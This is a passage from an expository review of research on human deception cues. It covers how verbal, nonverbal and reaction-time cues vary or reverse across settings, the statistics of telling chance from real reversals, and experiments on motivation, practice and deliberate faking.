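The differences were larger when she grouped the studies by motivation. Highly motivated liars used fewer sensory words than truth-tellers, with an effect of −0.21 or −0.25 depending on how she defined the category. For moderately motivated speakers, the effect was −0.12 under both definitions. Unmotivated liars tended to use more sensory words than truth-tellers, with effects of 0.22 and 0.29.

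The effect changes steadily across levels of motivation, which makes the pattern more convincing than a comparison of two groups would be. But Hauch had predicted that motivated liars would control their wording better, so that they would differ less from truth-tellers. She also had very few studies with highly motivated speakers, and some of those used statements from real criminal cases, where suspects differ from students in many ways besides how much they want to be believed.

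Truth-tellers' behavior may again be part of the explanation. Someone who has nothing to gain from being believed can describe a real afternoon in two plain sentences, while a liar has to invent something and may add detail to it. When both have a reason to be convincing, the truth-teller can add sights and sounds from memory.

Reality monitoring makes the same prediction for words about time as for sensory words, but the results differed. Liars used fewer words about time only when they had no special motivation (−0.20). A general loss of detail in motivated lies therefore can't explain both this result and the reversal for sensory words.

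### Cues that varied without reversing

Negative emotion words were more frequent in lies wherever Hauch reported a difference. On her narrower definition, the effect was 0.57 for personal experiences, 0.65 for negative events and 0.79 in face-to-face exchanges. It was 1.03 for highly motivated speakers and 0.19 for unmotivated ones. She found no such difference for moderately motivated speakers, which is odd if motivation drives the effect. Among the specific emotions, only anger words were more frequent in lies (0.27), while anxiety and sadness words showed no difference. If fear of discovery were the cause, one would expect anxiety words to increase most.

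Negations such as "no" and "never" also kept their direction. They were more frequent in lies overall (0.15), and the difference was larger when the event was negative (0.42) or when people wrote by hand (0.60). Words such as "but" and "except" kept their direction too. They were less frequent in lies overall (−0.24), especially in accounts of neutral events (−0.47). These results offer little evidence that any of these cues reverses.

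The next table lists the averages with opposite signs. It omits the result for length because Hauch's discussion gives no matching figure for the specialised software and doesn't name the cue for conversations by computer.

| Cue | More frequent in lies | Less frequent in lies | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech disturbances | No incentive: 0.13 | Incentive: −0.10 | DePaulo and colleagues |
| Speech disturbances | Other lies: 0.17 | Lies about transgressions: −0.24 | DePaulo and colleagues |
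| Filled pauses | No incentive: 0.09 | Incentive: −0.13 | DePaulo and colleagues |
| Eye contact | No incentive: 0.09 | Incentive: −0.15 | DePaulo and colleagues |
| "I", "me", "my" | Neutral event: 0.25 | Negative event: −0.27 | Hauch |
| "I", "me", "my" | No interaction: 0.22 | Face to face: −0.34 | Hauch |
| Sensory words | No motivation: 0.22 and 0.29 | High motivation: −0.21 and −0.25 | Hauch |

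The difference between groups was statistically significant in all of Hauch's rows in the table. She classified 18 of her studies as about negative events and 17 as about neutral ones, but fewer may have contributed to the average for any one cue, because not every researcher had counted every category of word. She compared settings only for cues with at least 13 studies across all settings, so the average for one setting could come from only a few studies. She also tested 25 cues against six moderators and discussed only the significant results, so some of them may be due to chance.

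### Features of content that people rate

A machine could count or measure most of the cues in the table. Meta-analyses of the content of speakers' statements have found larger effects. Hauch describes a 2015 meta-analysis by Amado and colleagues of 18 studies of children's statements, which covered the 19 criteria of Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a checklist that forensic psychologists use to assess whether a statement comes from real experience. Nearly all the criteria were more frequent in true statements, with medium to large effects. So children, who produced outliers in the word counts, gave results in the expected direction when human judges rated the content of their statements.

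In a second meta-analysis, Hauch found high agreement among judges' ratings on most of the 19 criteria.

*The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) is a more recent synthesis that covers three newer cues. A complication is something that made events less straightforward, such as waiting for a friend at the wrong entrance. Common knowledge details are things anyone could say about such an occasion, such as that the museum had a lot of paintings. A self-handicapping strategy is a justification for not giving information, such as "it was too dark to see what he was wearing".

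Liars reported fewer complications than truth-tellers, with effects between −0.51 and −0.62. They gave more common knowledge details (0.40 to 0.46) and used more self-handicapping strategies (0.37 to 0.50), but gave less detail overall (−0.28 to −0.45). Vrij and colleagues found that the results did not depend on the scenario, the speakers' motivation, the modality or the interview technique.

Failing to find a moderator doesn't prove that the effects are the same everywhere, and the researchers had introduced the three cues themselves. Still, a cue of this size is much harder to reverse. If a change of setting shifted every cue by 0.2 towards the opposite sign, a cue at −0.55 would become −0.35 and keep its direction, but a cue at −0.10, typical of those DePaulo and colleagues analysed, would become 0.10. Weak cues may therefore reverse more often just because they start closer to zero,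 even if settings affect them no more than they affect strong ones.

### Similar labels with opposite signs

Some results that look like reversals come from different measurements with similar names. In DePaulo and colleagues' synthesis, liars seemed more uncertain than truth-tellers (0.30, from ten estimates). In Hauch's synthesis, they used slightly fewer tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" (−0.13). These findings could both hold in the same setting, because people who heard or saw the speaker judged how uncertain the speaker seemed, while computers counted words in transcripts. DePaulo and colleagues also had three estimates for tentative phrasing, which also averaged negative, though not significantly (−0.16).

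Liars admitted a lack of memory less often than truth-tellers in DePaulo and colleagues' synthesis, but they used more self-handicapping strategies in Vrij and colleagues' synthesis. A liar may avoid a plain admission such as "I don't remember the colour" for fear of seeming evasive. A self-handicapping answer, such as "I don't remember the colour because it was years ago", gives the listener a reason not to ask again. An interviewer who records both answers as "gaps in memory" will combine a sign of truth with a sign of lying.

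## Separating real reversals from chance

A weak cue to deception often points in opposite directions in two small studies by chance. A real reversal can produce similar results, so telling the two apart takes larger studies or experiments designed for the purpose.

### Two explanations for the same results

Suppose first that a cue has a true effect of 0.10 everywhere. Each study compares 30 lies with 30 truths, all from different people. The standard error, which measures how far a study's result typically falls from the true effect, is then approximately

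$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{30} + \frac{1}{30}} \approx 0.26$$

When a cue's true effect is 0.10 and a study's standard error is about 0.26, the study gets the wrong sign if chance lowers its result by more than 0.10, or 0.39 standard errors. This happens 35% of the time if the errors are normally distributed.

Now suppose that the true effect still averages 0.10 but varies across settings with a standard deviation of 0.25. Zero is 0.4 standard deviations below the average, so the cue really is less frequent in lies in 34% of settings. The 95% prediction interval for the true effect in a new setting is 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.25, or −0.39 to 0.59. In practice the interval would be wider, because researchers have to estimate both the average and the standard deviation.

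| | Same true effect everywhere | True effect varies |
|---|---|---|
| Settings where the sign is truly negative | 0% | 34% |
| Studies with a negative result, 30 lies and 30 truths | 35% | 39% |
| Studies with a negative result, 1,000 lies and 1,000 truths | 1% | 35% |

Counting how many studies find each sign is nearly useless when the studies are small. A researcher would need about 1,000 small studies to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 39% rate of wrong signs from a 35% rate. With 1,000 lies and 1,000 truths per study, the standard error falls to 0.045, and chance produces the wrong sign only about 1% of the time. If a third of studies this large still disagree with the rest about the sign, the cue does reverse.

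The sizes of the effects are more informative than their signs. The standard deviation of results from small studies is 0.26 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. With 20 small studies, a standard test for heterogeneity would detect the extra spread about 70% of the time, but it wouldn't identify the settings where the cue reverses. In the second case, 37% of the negative results from small studies would come from settings where the true effect is positive.

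Real cues vary by more than chance. A table in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) lists the 26 cues for which DePaulo and colleagues had at least ten estimates. Eight had a statistically significant average, and six of those eight were heterogeneous. The table gives no heterogeneity result for the other 18, which would probably include any cue that reverses often, because its average would be near zero.

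### Why early estimates are too large

In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, the psychologist Luke used Monte Carlo simulations to examine how far the published effects of cues can be trusted. In such a simulation, the researcher chooses a true effect, and a computer randomly generates the results of many imaginary studies. The researcher can then imitate real research practices, such as leaving disappointing results unpublished, and compare the average of the remaining results with the true effect. Arithmetic with the cue from the first calculation shows how each problem Luke identified (low power, publication bias and few estimates) exaggerates effects.

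Power is a study's chance of detecting an effect that exists. With 30 lies and 30 truths, an observed effect must be about 0.5 or more in either direction to reach statistical significance. If the true effect is 0.10, power is only about 7%. Significant results in the right direction then average about 0.6, six times the true effect. About one significant result in seven has the wrong sign and will look like a strong reversal to the researcher who obtained it.

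Publication bias can inflate a cue's average effect. If journals publish every significant result in the expected direction but only one in five of the others, the average published effect is about 0.2, twice the true effect. A preference for expected results also hides reversals, while a preference for surprising results would lead journals to publish more reversals that aren't real.

The number of estimates matters because reviewers and practitioners pay most attention to the strongest cues. Suppose that 50 cues are unrelated to deception and researchers have studied each three times, with 30 lies and 30 truths per study. The largest of the 50 averages will typically be about 0.37 in one direction or the other. With 30 studies of each cue, it would be about 0.12. The cues that stand out in a review therefore often have the least evidence behind them.

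Luke concluded that the literature was too uninformative to show whether any given effect was real or a false positive. That applies to apparent reversals too, because they usually depend on even fewer studies than the overall average does.

If early estimates are inflated, effects should shrink as evidence accumulates. In a 2015 chapter on nonverbal lie detection, Bond, Levine and Hartwig reported that the longer researchers had studied a cue, the smaller its average effect tended to be. Levine gives the example of vocal pitch, whose average effect was 2.26 in a 1981 meta-analysis, 0.21 in 2003 and 0.18 in 2006. The average for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 in 1981 to 0.39 in 2003. In a well-designed 1985 experiment by deTurck and Miller, six cues, including pauses and hand gestures, distinguished liars even from equally aroused truth-tellers, with effects between 0.72 and 1.18. Later averages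 for such cues were mostly close to zero.

Cue effects don't always decline over time. Hand movements had an average effect of 0.00 across 29 studies in the 2003 synthesis, but 0.38 (ignoring direction) across only five studies in a 2007 synthesis. Levine suspects that the later reviewers used stricter criteria for including studies. He writes that cue effects are highly significant in one study "only to vanish or even reverse ...".

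Real reversals could produce a decline too. If researchers first study a cue where it works well and then try it in other settings, some of the new effects will have the opposite sign and the average will fall. Repeating the early studies in their original setting would separate the two explanations. The effects should be large again if the cue depends on the setting, but small if the first results were inflated.

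### Comparing groups of studies

Most of the apparent reversals in the meta-analyses come from comparing subgroups of studies. A subgroup's average is less reliable than the overall average because it uses fewer studies. Suppose that a cue's true effect is 0.10 everywhere and that each of two subgroups contains five studies, each with 30 lies and 30 truths. The two subgroup averages will have opposite signs 31% of the time.

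A significance test guards against mistaking chance for a real reversal in a single comparison, but not in a long series of comparisons. Hauch's 25 cues and six moderators, for example, allow up to 150 tests. If no moderator had any effect, an average of seven or eight of those tests would still be significant at the usual 5% level.

A genuine difference between two groups may mean only that the cue is weaker in one of them. A stricter test requires both averages to differ significantly from zero, in opposite directions. In the example with five studies per group, chance would produce such a result in fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons.

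The strict test still can't show what caused the reversal. If the highly motivated liars are mostly criminal suspects and the others are students, the cause could be age, fear or a sceptical interviewer rather than motivation. Adding more studies of the same two kinds would make motivation look like a better-supported explanation even if it were wrong. Statistical adjustment can help if these features sometimes occur separately, for instance if some studies ask suspects to describe neutral events, but there are rarely enough such studies.

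### What would establish a reversal

The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned people to lie or tell the truth in one of two randomly assigned settings. Before collecting the data, the researchers would specify the cue, how they would measure it, and whether they expected liars to show more or less of it than truth-tellers in each setting.

Such an experiment needs more people than most experiments on deception have had. If the true effects in the two settings are 0.20 and −0.20, an 80% chance that both will be significant requires about 515 lies and 515 truths in each setting, or about 2,060 statements in total, each from a different person. Asking each person for both a lie and a truth, as Taylor and colleagues did in their study of pronouns, requires fewer people. If the two statements correlate at 0.5 (people who often say "I" in one tend to say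 it often in the other), about 260 people per setting are enough.

Researchers can't randomly assign a speaker's culture or age, but they can give every group the same task, topic and interviewer, and check that the measure works equally well in each group's language. They should also repeat the study with new speakers and a new topic. Otherwise, an apparent reversal between two cultures might be due to the particular students sampled, or might occur only when people describe one topic, such as a holiday.

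### Accuracy that doesn't depend on the setting

Hartwig and Bond's *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014) provides the broadest evidence that lies are about equally detectable in different settings. They collected 144 samples, with more than 9,300 speakers, in which researchers had used two or more cues to predict which statements were lies. They estimated that such predictions would be right nearly 68% of the time.

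Hartwig and Bond used the multiple correlation, *R*, which measures how closely a weighted combination of cues matches the truth about who lied. It averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.55 for highly motivated speakers and 0.54 for unmotivated ones, 0.50 for students and 0.55 for other people, and between 0.48 and 0.56 in every other group. None of these differences was significant, although only 16 samples had highly motivated speakers. Hartwig and Bond suggest that a tense situation may affect liars and truth-tellers alike, leaving the difference between them about the same.

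But the 68% is a reasonable rough estimate, not the result of testing the cues on new statements. The researchers in these studies already knew who had lied and chose the weights that best fitted their own data, which makes any combination of cues look better than it is. With ten useless cues and 64 statements, *R* would average about 0.4. To correct for this, Hartwig and Bond used a formula that estimates how well the weights would work on new statements. It reduced *R* to 0.42, which they converted to an accuracy of 67.86%. They applied the formula once, to averages across all the studies, although some studies had used two cues and one had used 255.

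A stable *R* also doesn't mean that the cues are stable, because *R* has no sign. Suppose that liars say "I" more often than truth-tellers in one study and less often in another. The researchers in each study choose weights to fit their own speakers, so *R* can be 0.52 in both. Anyone who used the first study's weights on the second would do worse than chance. Every cue could reverse between students and suspects without changing any of Hartwig and Bond's averages.

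Hartwig and Bond acknowledge other researchers' suggestion that high-stakes lies might come with different cues, but they considered the question, though interesting, outside the scope of their analysis. Answering it requires keeping the cue weights fixed and testing them on a new collection of statements, as researchers have done with trained classifiers.

### Level of detail

Showing that a cue keeps its sign requires tracking the same cue across settings. The best candidate for a consistent cue is the level of detail, which is lower in lies. DePaulo and colleagues found an average effect of −0.30 from 24 estimates. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) write in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* that Luke's simulations suggested the effect of every cue except detail was inflated.

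Detail is one of the heterogeneous cues in Levine's table, but its average effect is further from zero than most. If its true effect averaged −0.30 across settings, with a standard deviation of 0.25, it would reverse in about 12% of them, compared with about 34% for a cue that averaged 0.10 with the same standard deviation.

Some researchers count only details that an investigator could check, such as a card payment or a named companion, which liars have a reason to avoid. In *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons, liars gave fewer of these details (−0.49, 95% CI −0.74 to −0.25). The effect was larger for suspects' alibis and smaller when speakers had an incentive to appear credible. Palena, Caso and colleagues, in *The Verifiability Approach*, found a similar average of −0.42 across 20 comparisons. Their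 result depended on whether the statement was about an event and whether the interviewer had warned speakers that someone would check their details.

These averages are almost certainly not due to chance, but that doesn't guarantee that the next study will find an effect in the same direction. The first average has a surprisingly wide confidence interval. If each of the 28 comparisons had 30 liars and 30 truth-tellers, sampling error alone would give an interval of about ±0.10, not ±0.25. To produce the extra width, the true effects would need a standard deviation of about 0.6. If they were normally distributed, about one setting in five would then have the opposite sign. This is a rough calculation, and a few very large effects in the expected direction could produce the same width without any reversals.

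### Judging by detail alone

Ordinary people can use this cue. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine experiments in which some people were asked to judge statements by a single good cue and ignore everything else. In the first three, people read handwritten alibis from students. The truth-tellers had spent the last 15 minutes on ordinary campus activities, and the liars had staged the theft of an exam. Readers who judged truthfulness in any way they liked could hardly tell the two groups apart, but those who rated only how detailed or how verifiable each alibi was gave clearly higher ratings to the true ones.

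In the second and third experiments combined, ratings of detail differed between truths and lies by 1.11 standard deviations. This figure isn't comparable with an effect size for the cue itself, because it measures how consistently readers rated truths as more detailed, and each reader's ratings were averaged over several statements. When trained coders counted the verifiable details in the same alibis, the effect was −0.69.

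Verschuere and colleagues found the best cut-off for the ratings in one experiment and applied it to the ratings in the other. The cut-off classified 65% to 70% of the alibis correctly, compared with 50% to 52% for unguided judgements. Both experiments used the same 64 alibis, so this tested the cut-off on new readers but not on new speakers.

The sixth experiment comes closer. Four interviewers questioned 44 students in person, rated the detail of their answers from 0 to 10 and classified anyone who scored 6 or more as truthful. The cut-off was an informed guess rather than fitted to the data. The interviewers correctly classified 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. With only 44 speakers, the 95% confidence interval for overall accuracy runs from about 65% to 89%.

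The results depended on which cues people used. In the seventh experiment, people who rated how much speakers looked away gave lies and truths almost the same ratings. In the last two experiments, people who used only detail were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for those who also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting.

Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the last two experiments with 549 new participants. People who judged by detail and had an explicit decision rule were right 67% of the time, about the same as before. But those who used several cues were right 64% of the time, so the advantage of a single cue fell from seven percentage points to three. Without an explicit rule, people who used only detail did slightly worse than those who used several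 cues (62%). The replication supports the usefulness of detail but gives little support to the claim that other cues reduce accuracy.

Lob, Verschuere and colleagues reused recordings from the sixth experiment to test whether a speaker's manner could mislead people who were trying to judge by detail. In their second study, people who judged by detail were right 84% of the time when liars and truth-tellers looked away equally often. When the truth-tellers looked away and the liars didn't, accuracy fell to 60%, hardly better than unguided judgement.

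Gaze may not be the reason, because each set contained only four lies and four truths, and the sets also differed in detail. The original interviewers had rated the truths in the first set 7.0 for detail on average and the lies 3.0. In the set with misleading gaze, the averages were 6.5 and 4.5, so the cue people were supposed to use was half as strong. Unguided judges, who were free to rely on gaze, did equally well with both sets (57%), which also suggests that the difference in detail mattered more.

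All these speakers lied on instruction, and those in the alibi and interview experiments described something they had supposedly just done at a university. Verschuere and colleagues say their evidence for the method is limited to cases where truth-tellers can and will give specifics. An honest person who remembers little of an ordinary evening two years ago, or who wants to protect a friend, may give less detail than a liar with a prepared story. High stakes could also lead liars to add detail deliberately.

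## Experiments on motivation, preparation and practice

Experimenters can separate the effects of motivation and preparation from other differences between studies by changing only the liar's situation. But many experimenters measured only how often listeners caught the lies, which isn't enough to tell whether any particular cue changed direction.

### The motivational impairment hypothesis

DePaulo, Lanier and Davis predicted in 1983 that people who badly want a lie to succeed choose their words better but have less control over their voice, face and body. Under this motivational impairment hypothesis, listeners who can see or hear the speaker should catch more of the lies told by highly motivated people, while listeners who have only the words should catch fewer.

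Burgoon and Floyd (2000), in *Testing for the Motivation Impairment Effect during Deceptive and Truthful Interaction*, explain the reasoning behind the motivation impairment hypothesis. Lying causes guilt, discomfort or fear, which the liar tries to hide. Highly motivated liars try harder but are also more aroused. They can put the extra effort into a plausible story, while the arousal shows in fidgeting or sweating that they can't control or don't notice. The hypothesis is narrower than the idea that people choke under pressure, which applies to honest people too.

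*The Motivational Enhancement Effect* (Woodworth, Hancock and Goorha, 2005) describes the 1983 experiment behind the hypothesis. Speakers tried to deceive a panel of judges. Highly motivated liars fooled the judges more often than less motivated liars did when the judges had only a typed transcript, but less often when the judges could also hear and see them. DePaulo and colleagues suggested that words may be easier to control than manner, or that the motivated liars may have concentrated so much on their words that they neglected their manner.

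So motivation helped liars in one channel and hurt them in another, but this doesn't mean that any cue reversed. If liars' voices are slightly higher-pitched than truth-tellers' without motivation and much higher-pitched with it, motivated liars will be easier to catch even though the cue has kept its direction. Burgoon and Floyd also object that researchers testing the hypothesis had inferred liars' behaviour from listeners' accuracy instead of measuring it. Most also hadn't checked whether their instructions made anyone more motivated.

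### Burgoon and Floyd's test

Burgoon and Floyd had students talk with a friend or a stranger about topics such as a recent mistake or their most unpleasant job. Each of the 64 speakers told the truth about two topics and lied about two others. Half told the truth first, and half lied first.

Before the conversation, speakers rated how much they wanted to deceive their partner successfully, maintain a good relationship and avoid embarrassment or nervousness. Nobody received a special incentive. Afterwards, speakers watched a recording and rated how closely they had monitored the conversation. Their partners and trained coders rated their behaviour.

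More motivated speakers mostly performed better, both when lying and when telling the truth. Among speakers who told the truth first, for example, the more they wanted to succeed, the more complete, clear and direct their partners found their lies (a correlation of 0.41). Speakers who monitored the conversation closely seemed more involved and expressive. The exception was speakers who most wanted to avoid nervousness. They seemed less pleasant and less dominant whether or not they were lying, which looks more like ordinary choking under pressure than a problem with deception.

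The evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests. The published table contains 156 correlations with the three goals that speakers rated beforehand, and about 17 of them are significant. Chance alone would produce about 16, because Burgoon and Floyd used one-tailed tests but marked significant results in both directions. The results for the monitoring ratings are clearer, but speakers gave those ratings after seeing how the conversation had gone, so the ratings may reflect skill or interest in the partner as much as motivation.

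Few of the speakers were probably indifferent to success, since their wish to deceive successfully averaged 9.1 among friends and 8.0 among strangers on a scale from 0 to 10. The experiment therefore can't rule out that motivation impairs speakers compared with people who don't care whether they are believed. But if motivation does improve truths and lies equally, the difference between them stays the same, and no cue weakens or reverses.

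### Motivated lies in typed conversations

Woodworth and colleagues tested whether the hypothesis holds when people type. They assigned 74 pairs of students to talk face to face or by computer, and one member of each pair lied about two of four topics. The researchers falsely told half of these speakers that skill at lying predicts success in jobs and friendships, and simply told the others to lie.

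Motivated liars were significantly more successful in the typed conversations, where their partners showed no sensitivity to the deception. This advantage did not appear face to face. Woodworth and colleagues point out that typing hides the liar's face and voice and allows time to compose and edit a message. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, but the 1983 result suggests that editing isn't necessary, because motivated liars in that study also did better when judges read transcripts of lies told aloud.

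Motivation may also have changed which lies people told. Highly motivated speakers rated their own statements as less truthful overall, at 5.3 out of 10 compared with 5.9. If they told bolder lies, their partners may have been responding to what they said as well as how they said it.

### Planning and rehearsal

Planning a lie means thinking about it before telling it, and rehearsing it also involves practising the answer. A person can lie repeatedly about many things without having rehearsed the next lie.

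Planning seems to help liars. Burgoon and Floyd cite a 1985 experiment by Greene and colleagues in which liars who had time to plan kept their delays short. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (2019) cites Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, which found that listeners caught fewer lies when speakers had known in advance that they would have to lie. Both results are consistent with planning weakening the cues, but neither shows that planned lies came faster than truths.

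Asking speakers to do something unexpected, such as draw the layout of a place they claim to have visited, should remove the benefit of preparation. When Vrij and colleagues made such requests, liars found them harder than truth-tellers did, and the researchers could classify 80% of the speakers correctly.

*A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?* (Hu, Chen and Fu, 2012) summarises the main evidence on rehearsal, which comes from Walczyk and colleagues. In a test of response speed, people who had prepared and practised their lies told them faster than other people told unpractised ones. Because this compares lies only with other lies, it shows that the delay in lying shrank, but not whether lies became as fast as truths, or faster. The liars had both planned and rehearsed, so either could have made the difference.

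### Lying repeatedly

In *Learning to Lie* (2012), Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues trained students to lie in a computer task. The students pressed a key to answer yes-or-no questions about their day, such as "Did you drink water?", and the colour of the answer labels told them whether to lie. The cue to deception was how much longer they took to lie than to tell the truth.

The 42 students included in the analysis went through three phases. In the first and last, everyone lied half the time. In the middle phase, one group lied on 75% of the questions, one on 50% and one on 25%. The researchers created these proportions with a set of practice questions, which the 75% group always answered with a lie and the 25% group always answered truthfully. On a separate set of questions, everyone continued to lie half the time.

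The table gives the extra time that lies took, in milliseconds.

| Share of lies during training | Other questions: before | Other questions: during training | Other questions: after | Practice questions: before | Practice questions: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 222 | 53 | 180 | 111 | 24 |
| 50% | 148 | 145 | 171 | 226 | 131 |
| 25% | 163 | 239 | 127 | 189 | 269 |

Frequent lying greatly reduced the delay on the other questions while the students kept it up, but afterwards lies on those questions again took 180 milliseconds longer than truths. The delay stayed small only on the practice questions, so the students seem to have learned particular lies rather than a general skill.

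Even that lasting effect is uncertain. The group that lied most already had the smallest delay on the practice questions before training, and the change over time did not differ significantly between groups. That group's final delay was 24 milliseconds, but with only about 14 students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −147 to 195 milliseconds. Practice shrank the average delay, but the experiment was far too small to show whether practice removed or reversed the delay.

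Part of the change may have come from slower truthful answers. The students in the 75% group had repeatedly lied in response to each practice question, then had to answer some of those questions truthfully. Van Bockstaele and colleagues report only the difference between lies and truths, so it isn't clear how much each changed.

Hu and colleagues trained people more directly. Their 48 participants pressed one key for their own name, birth date and home town and another for someone else's. In the deceptive part, they swapped the keys, denying their own identity. Everyone took the test twice, and what they did in between varied.

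Sixteen people did an unrelated task, and their delay did not change significantly. Another 16 learned that slow answers gave their lies away and were told to speed up. Their delay fell from 112 to 63 milliseconds. The last 16 were given the same instruction and also practised the deceptive answers 360 times, which reduced their delay from 109 to 16 milliseconds.

The remaining 16 milliseconds were not significantly different from zero (95% confidence interval about −7 to 39), so training removed most of the cue and possibly all of it. The cue did not reverse, although people had practised the lies hundreds of times and had received no extra practice at telling the truth, which favoured a reversal.

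Practice has not always helped this much. Van Bockstaele and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which the difference between lies and truths remained after practice, and another by Vendemia and colleagues in which practice reduced only the difference in errors. Participants in both experiments alternated between lying and telling the truth, which may have kept either response from becoming a habit.

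### Reaction times in 114 studies

*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) combined 114 computerised studies, with 3,307 participants in total. On average, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths. The effect size was 1.26, or 1.05 after correcting for publication bias.

These figures are on a different scale from those for most other cues, which makes them look much larger. Suchotzki and colleagues compared each person's lies with the same person's truths and divided the average difference by how much that difference varied between people. People who are slow to lie are usually slow to tell the truth as well, so the difference varies much less than the reaction times do. Suchotzki and colleagues estimated a typical correlation of 0.88 between reaction times for lies and truths. With that correlation, 1.05 corresponds to about 0.5 on the scale used for most other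 cues.

The effect of lying on the delay before answering may also be specific to computer tests. Suchotzki and colleagues included only studies with at least 20 lies and 20 truths per person, precise timing and no chance to prepare an answer after seeing the question. In DePaulo and colleagues' synthesis, which covered more natural conversations, the effect was only 0.02.

Instructions to lie as convincingly as possible reduced the effect, but it remained large. Suchotzki and colleagues note that this contradicts the motivational impairment hypothesis, though a liar who only presses a key shows little of the behaviour that motivation might impair. The instructions were also more common with some kinds of test than others. The reduction was not significant among studies that used the Concealed Information Test, which checks whether people recognise information they are trying to hide, such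 as details of a crime. Only six studies in the analysis offered an incentive such as money.

Suchotzki and colleagues suggest that motivation could shrink the delay because motivated people may concentrate better and lie faster, or may slow down their truthful answers to hide the difference.

None of the 114 studies found that lies were significantly faster than truths, and no moderator reversed the effect. Suchotzki and colleagues had excluded one study with an extreme result in the opposite direction (−6.91). In that study, participants answered "no" nine times out of ten, and every "yes" was truthful. People are slow to press a key they seldom use, so the apparent reversal probably had nothing to do with lying.

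### Deliberate faking

Results were different when experimenters taught people how to beat the test. Suchotzki and colleagues analysed 17 such studies separately and found an average effect of 0.13, not significantly different from zero. The effects varied widely between studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the published figures imply that about four in ten are negative, meaning lies would be faster than truths.

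Hu and colleagues describe a reversal in one of their earlier experiments, which used the autobiographical Implicit Association Test. In this test, people press one of two keys to sort statements about a crime and statements that are obviously true, such as "I am in front of a laptop", or obviously false. Someone who committed the crime is normally faster when the crime statements share a key with the true ones. After guilty participants were told to speed up when the crime statements shared a key with the false ones, they became faster in that part of the test, and the test classified them as innocent.

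They could do this because the test presents the two pairings in separate blocks. A person who knows how it works can hurry through one block or slow down in the other. The same instruction only shrank the delay in Hu and colleagues' identity test, which also used blocks. They suggest that a recent association with a mock crime is easier to override than a lifelong association with one's own name.

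The reversal therefore came from people deliberately controlling a cue they knew about. *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* (2021) states that no studies had reported a reversed effect of lying on reaction time. That is true for ordinary practice and motivation, but not for people who know how the test works and try to beat it.

### The Edinburgh treasure game

A speaker who controls a well-known sign of lying might also reverse it in conversation. Loy, Rohde and Corley studied this with a game at the University of Edinburgh in *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* (2018). Twenty-four pairs of players saw two similar drawings, such as a camel with one hump and a camel with two. The speaker knew which drawing hid some treasure and said where it was, truthfully or falsely. If the other player chose the wrong drawing, the speaker kept the treasure.

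Loy and colleagues let speakers choose when to lie. The speakers told the truth in 54% of 1,149 utterances, and their partners judged 48% of the utterances correctly. The researchers examined 19 possible cues, including "um", repeated words, gaze and hand movements.

Pauses, whether silent or filled with an "um", were more common in truths than in lies, but listeners treated them as a sign of lying. The odds that an utterance was true were 1.3 times as high if it contained a pause, which corresponds to an effect size of about −0.14. Hand and body movements, such as scratching or shifting position, were more common in lies, but listeners showed no sign of using them in their judgements.

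*Clues that suggest lying may be deceptive*, a University of Edinburgh news item about the experiment, describes both hesitations and hand gestures as more common in truths. The paper supports this for pauses, but hand movements were more common in lies.

Loy and colleagues suggest that speakers knew which behaviour sounds dishonest and suppressed it when they lied. The speakers could control their pauses but not their bodies, as the leakage theory predicts. To see how this could reverse a cue, suppose that 55% of truthful utterances contain a pause, that the effort of lying adds 4 percentage points, and that trying to sound fluent removes 11. Then 48% of lies contain a pause, and the odds of truth are about 1.3 times as high after a pause as without one, which matches the experiment.

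Effort probably added little in this game, because the liar only had to describe the other drawing. Loy and colleagues mention an experiment by Vrij and Heaven that varied how hard the lie was. Liars hesitated more than truth-tellers when they had to invent a reason for stealing a satellite television, but less when they lied about something simple, such as a person's appearance. This would be expected if effort outweighs control when a lie is difficult but not when it is easy.

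Control reverses the cue only if speakers suppress pauses more when lying than when telling the truth. Speakers in the game had an unusual reason to do this, because even when they told the truth, they wanted the partner to choose the wrong drawing and so hoped not to be believed. They then had no reason to sound fluent and might even have paused on purpose. Honest people usually want to be believed and may suppress their pauses too, which would weaken or remove the reversal.

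Loy and colleagues acknowledge that planning this kind of double bluff could be harder than lying and could itself cause pauses. They doubt that this difficulty explains the results, because it isn't clear why it would affect speech and gestures differently. Deliberate pauses could explain the difference, since it is easier to add an "um" than to fake a convincing fidget.

The result for pauses is also statistically fragile, because it was only just significant (*p* = 0.04) in an exploratory analysis of many cues. Loy and colleagues had excluded two further pairs because the speakers said they had deliberately manipulated their speech. If control explains the result, the remaining speakers must either not have noticed that they were controlling their speech or not have mentioned it.

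### What laboratory incentives can show

An experiment that randomly assigns an incentive can show that motivation caused a change, but only for the amount of motivation it creates. Woodworth and colleagues' instructions raised the average rated importance of deceiving the partner from 4.2 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale. In the Edinburgh game, some treasure was worth 20 points and some 5, and the winner received £1. The difference in points had no significant effect on any cue, but a stronger incentive, such as the prospect of prison, might still have one.

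It would be risky to assume that the trend in these results continues at higher levels of motivation. A small incentive may help liars concentrate, while a serious threat may frighten them so much that they lose control. The same cue could then weaken as motivation rises from low to moderate and strengthen again at levels no experiment has reached. Suchotzki and colleagues say that more extreme motivation might affect reaction times in ways the laboratory studies could not show.

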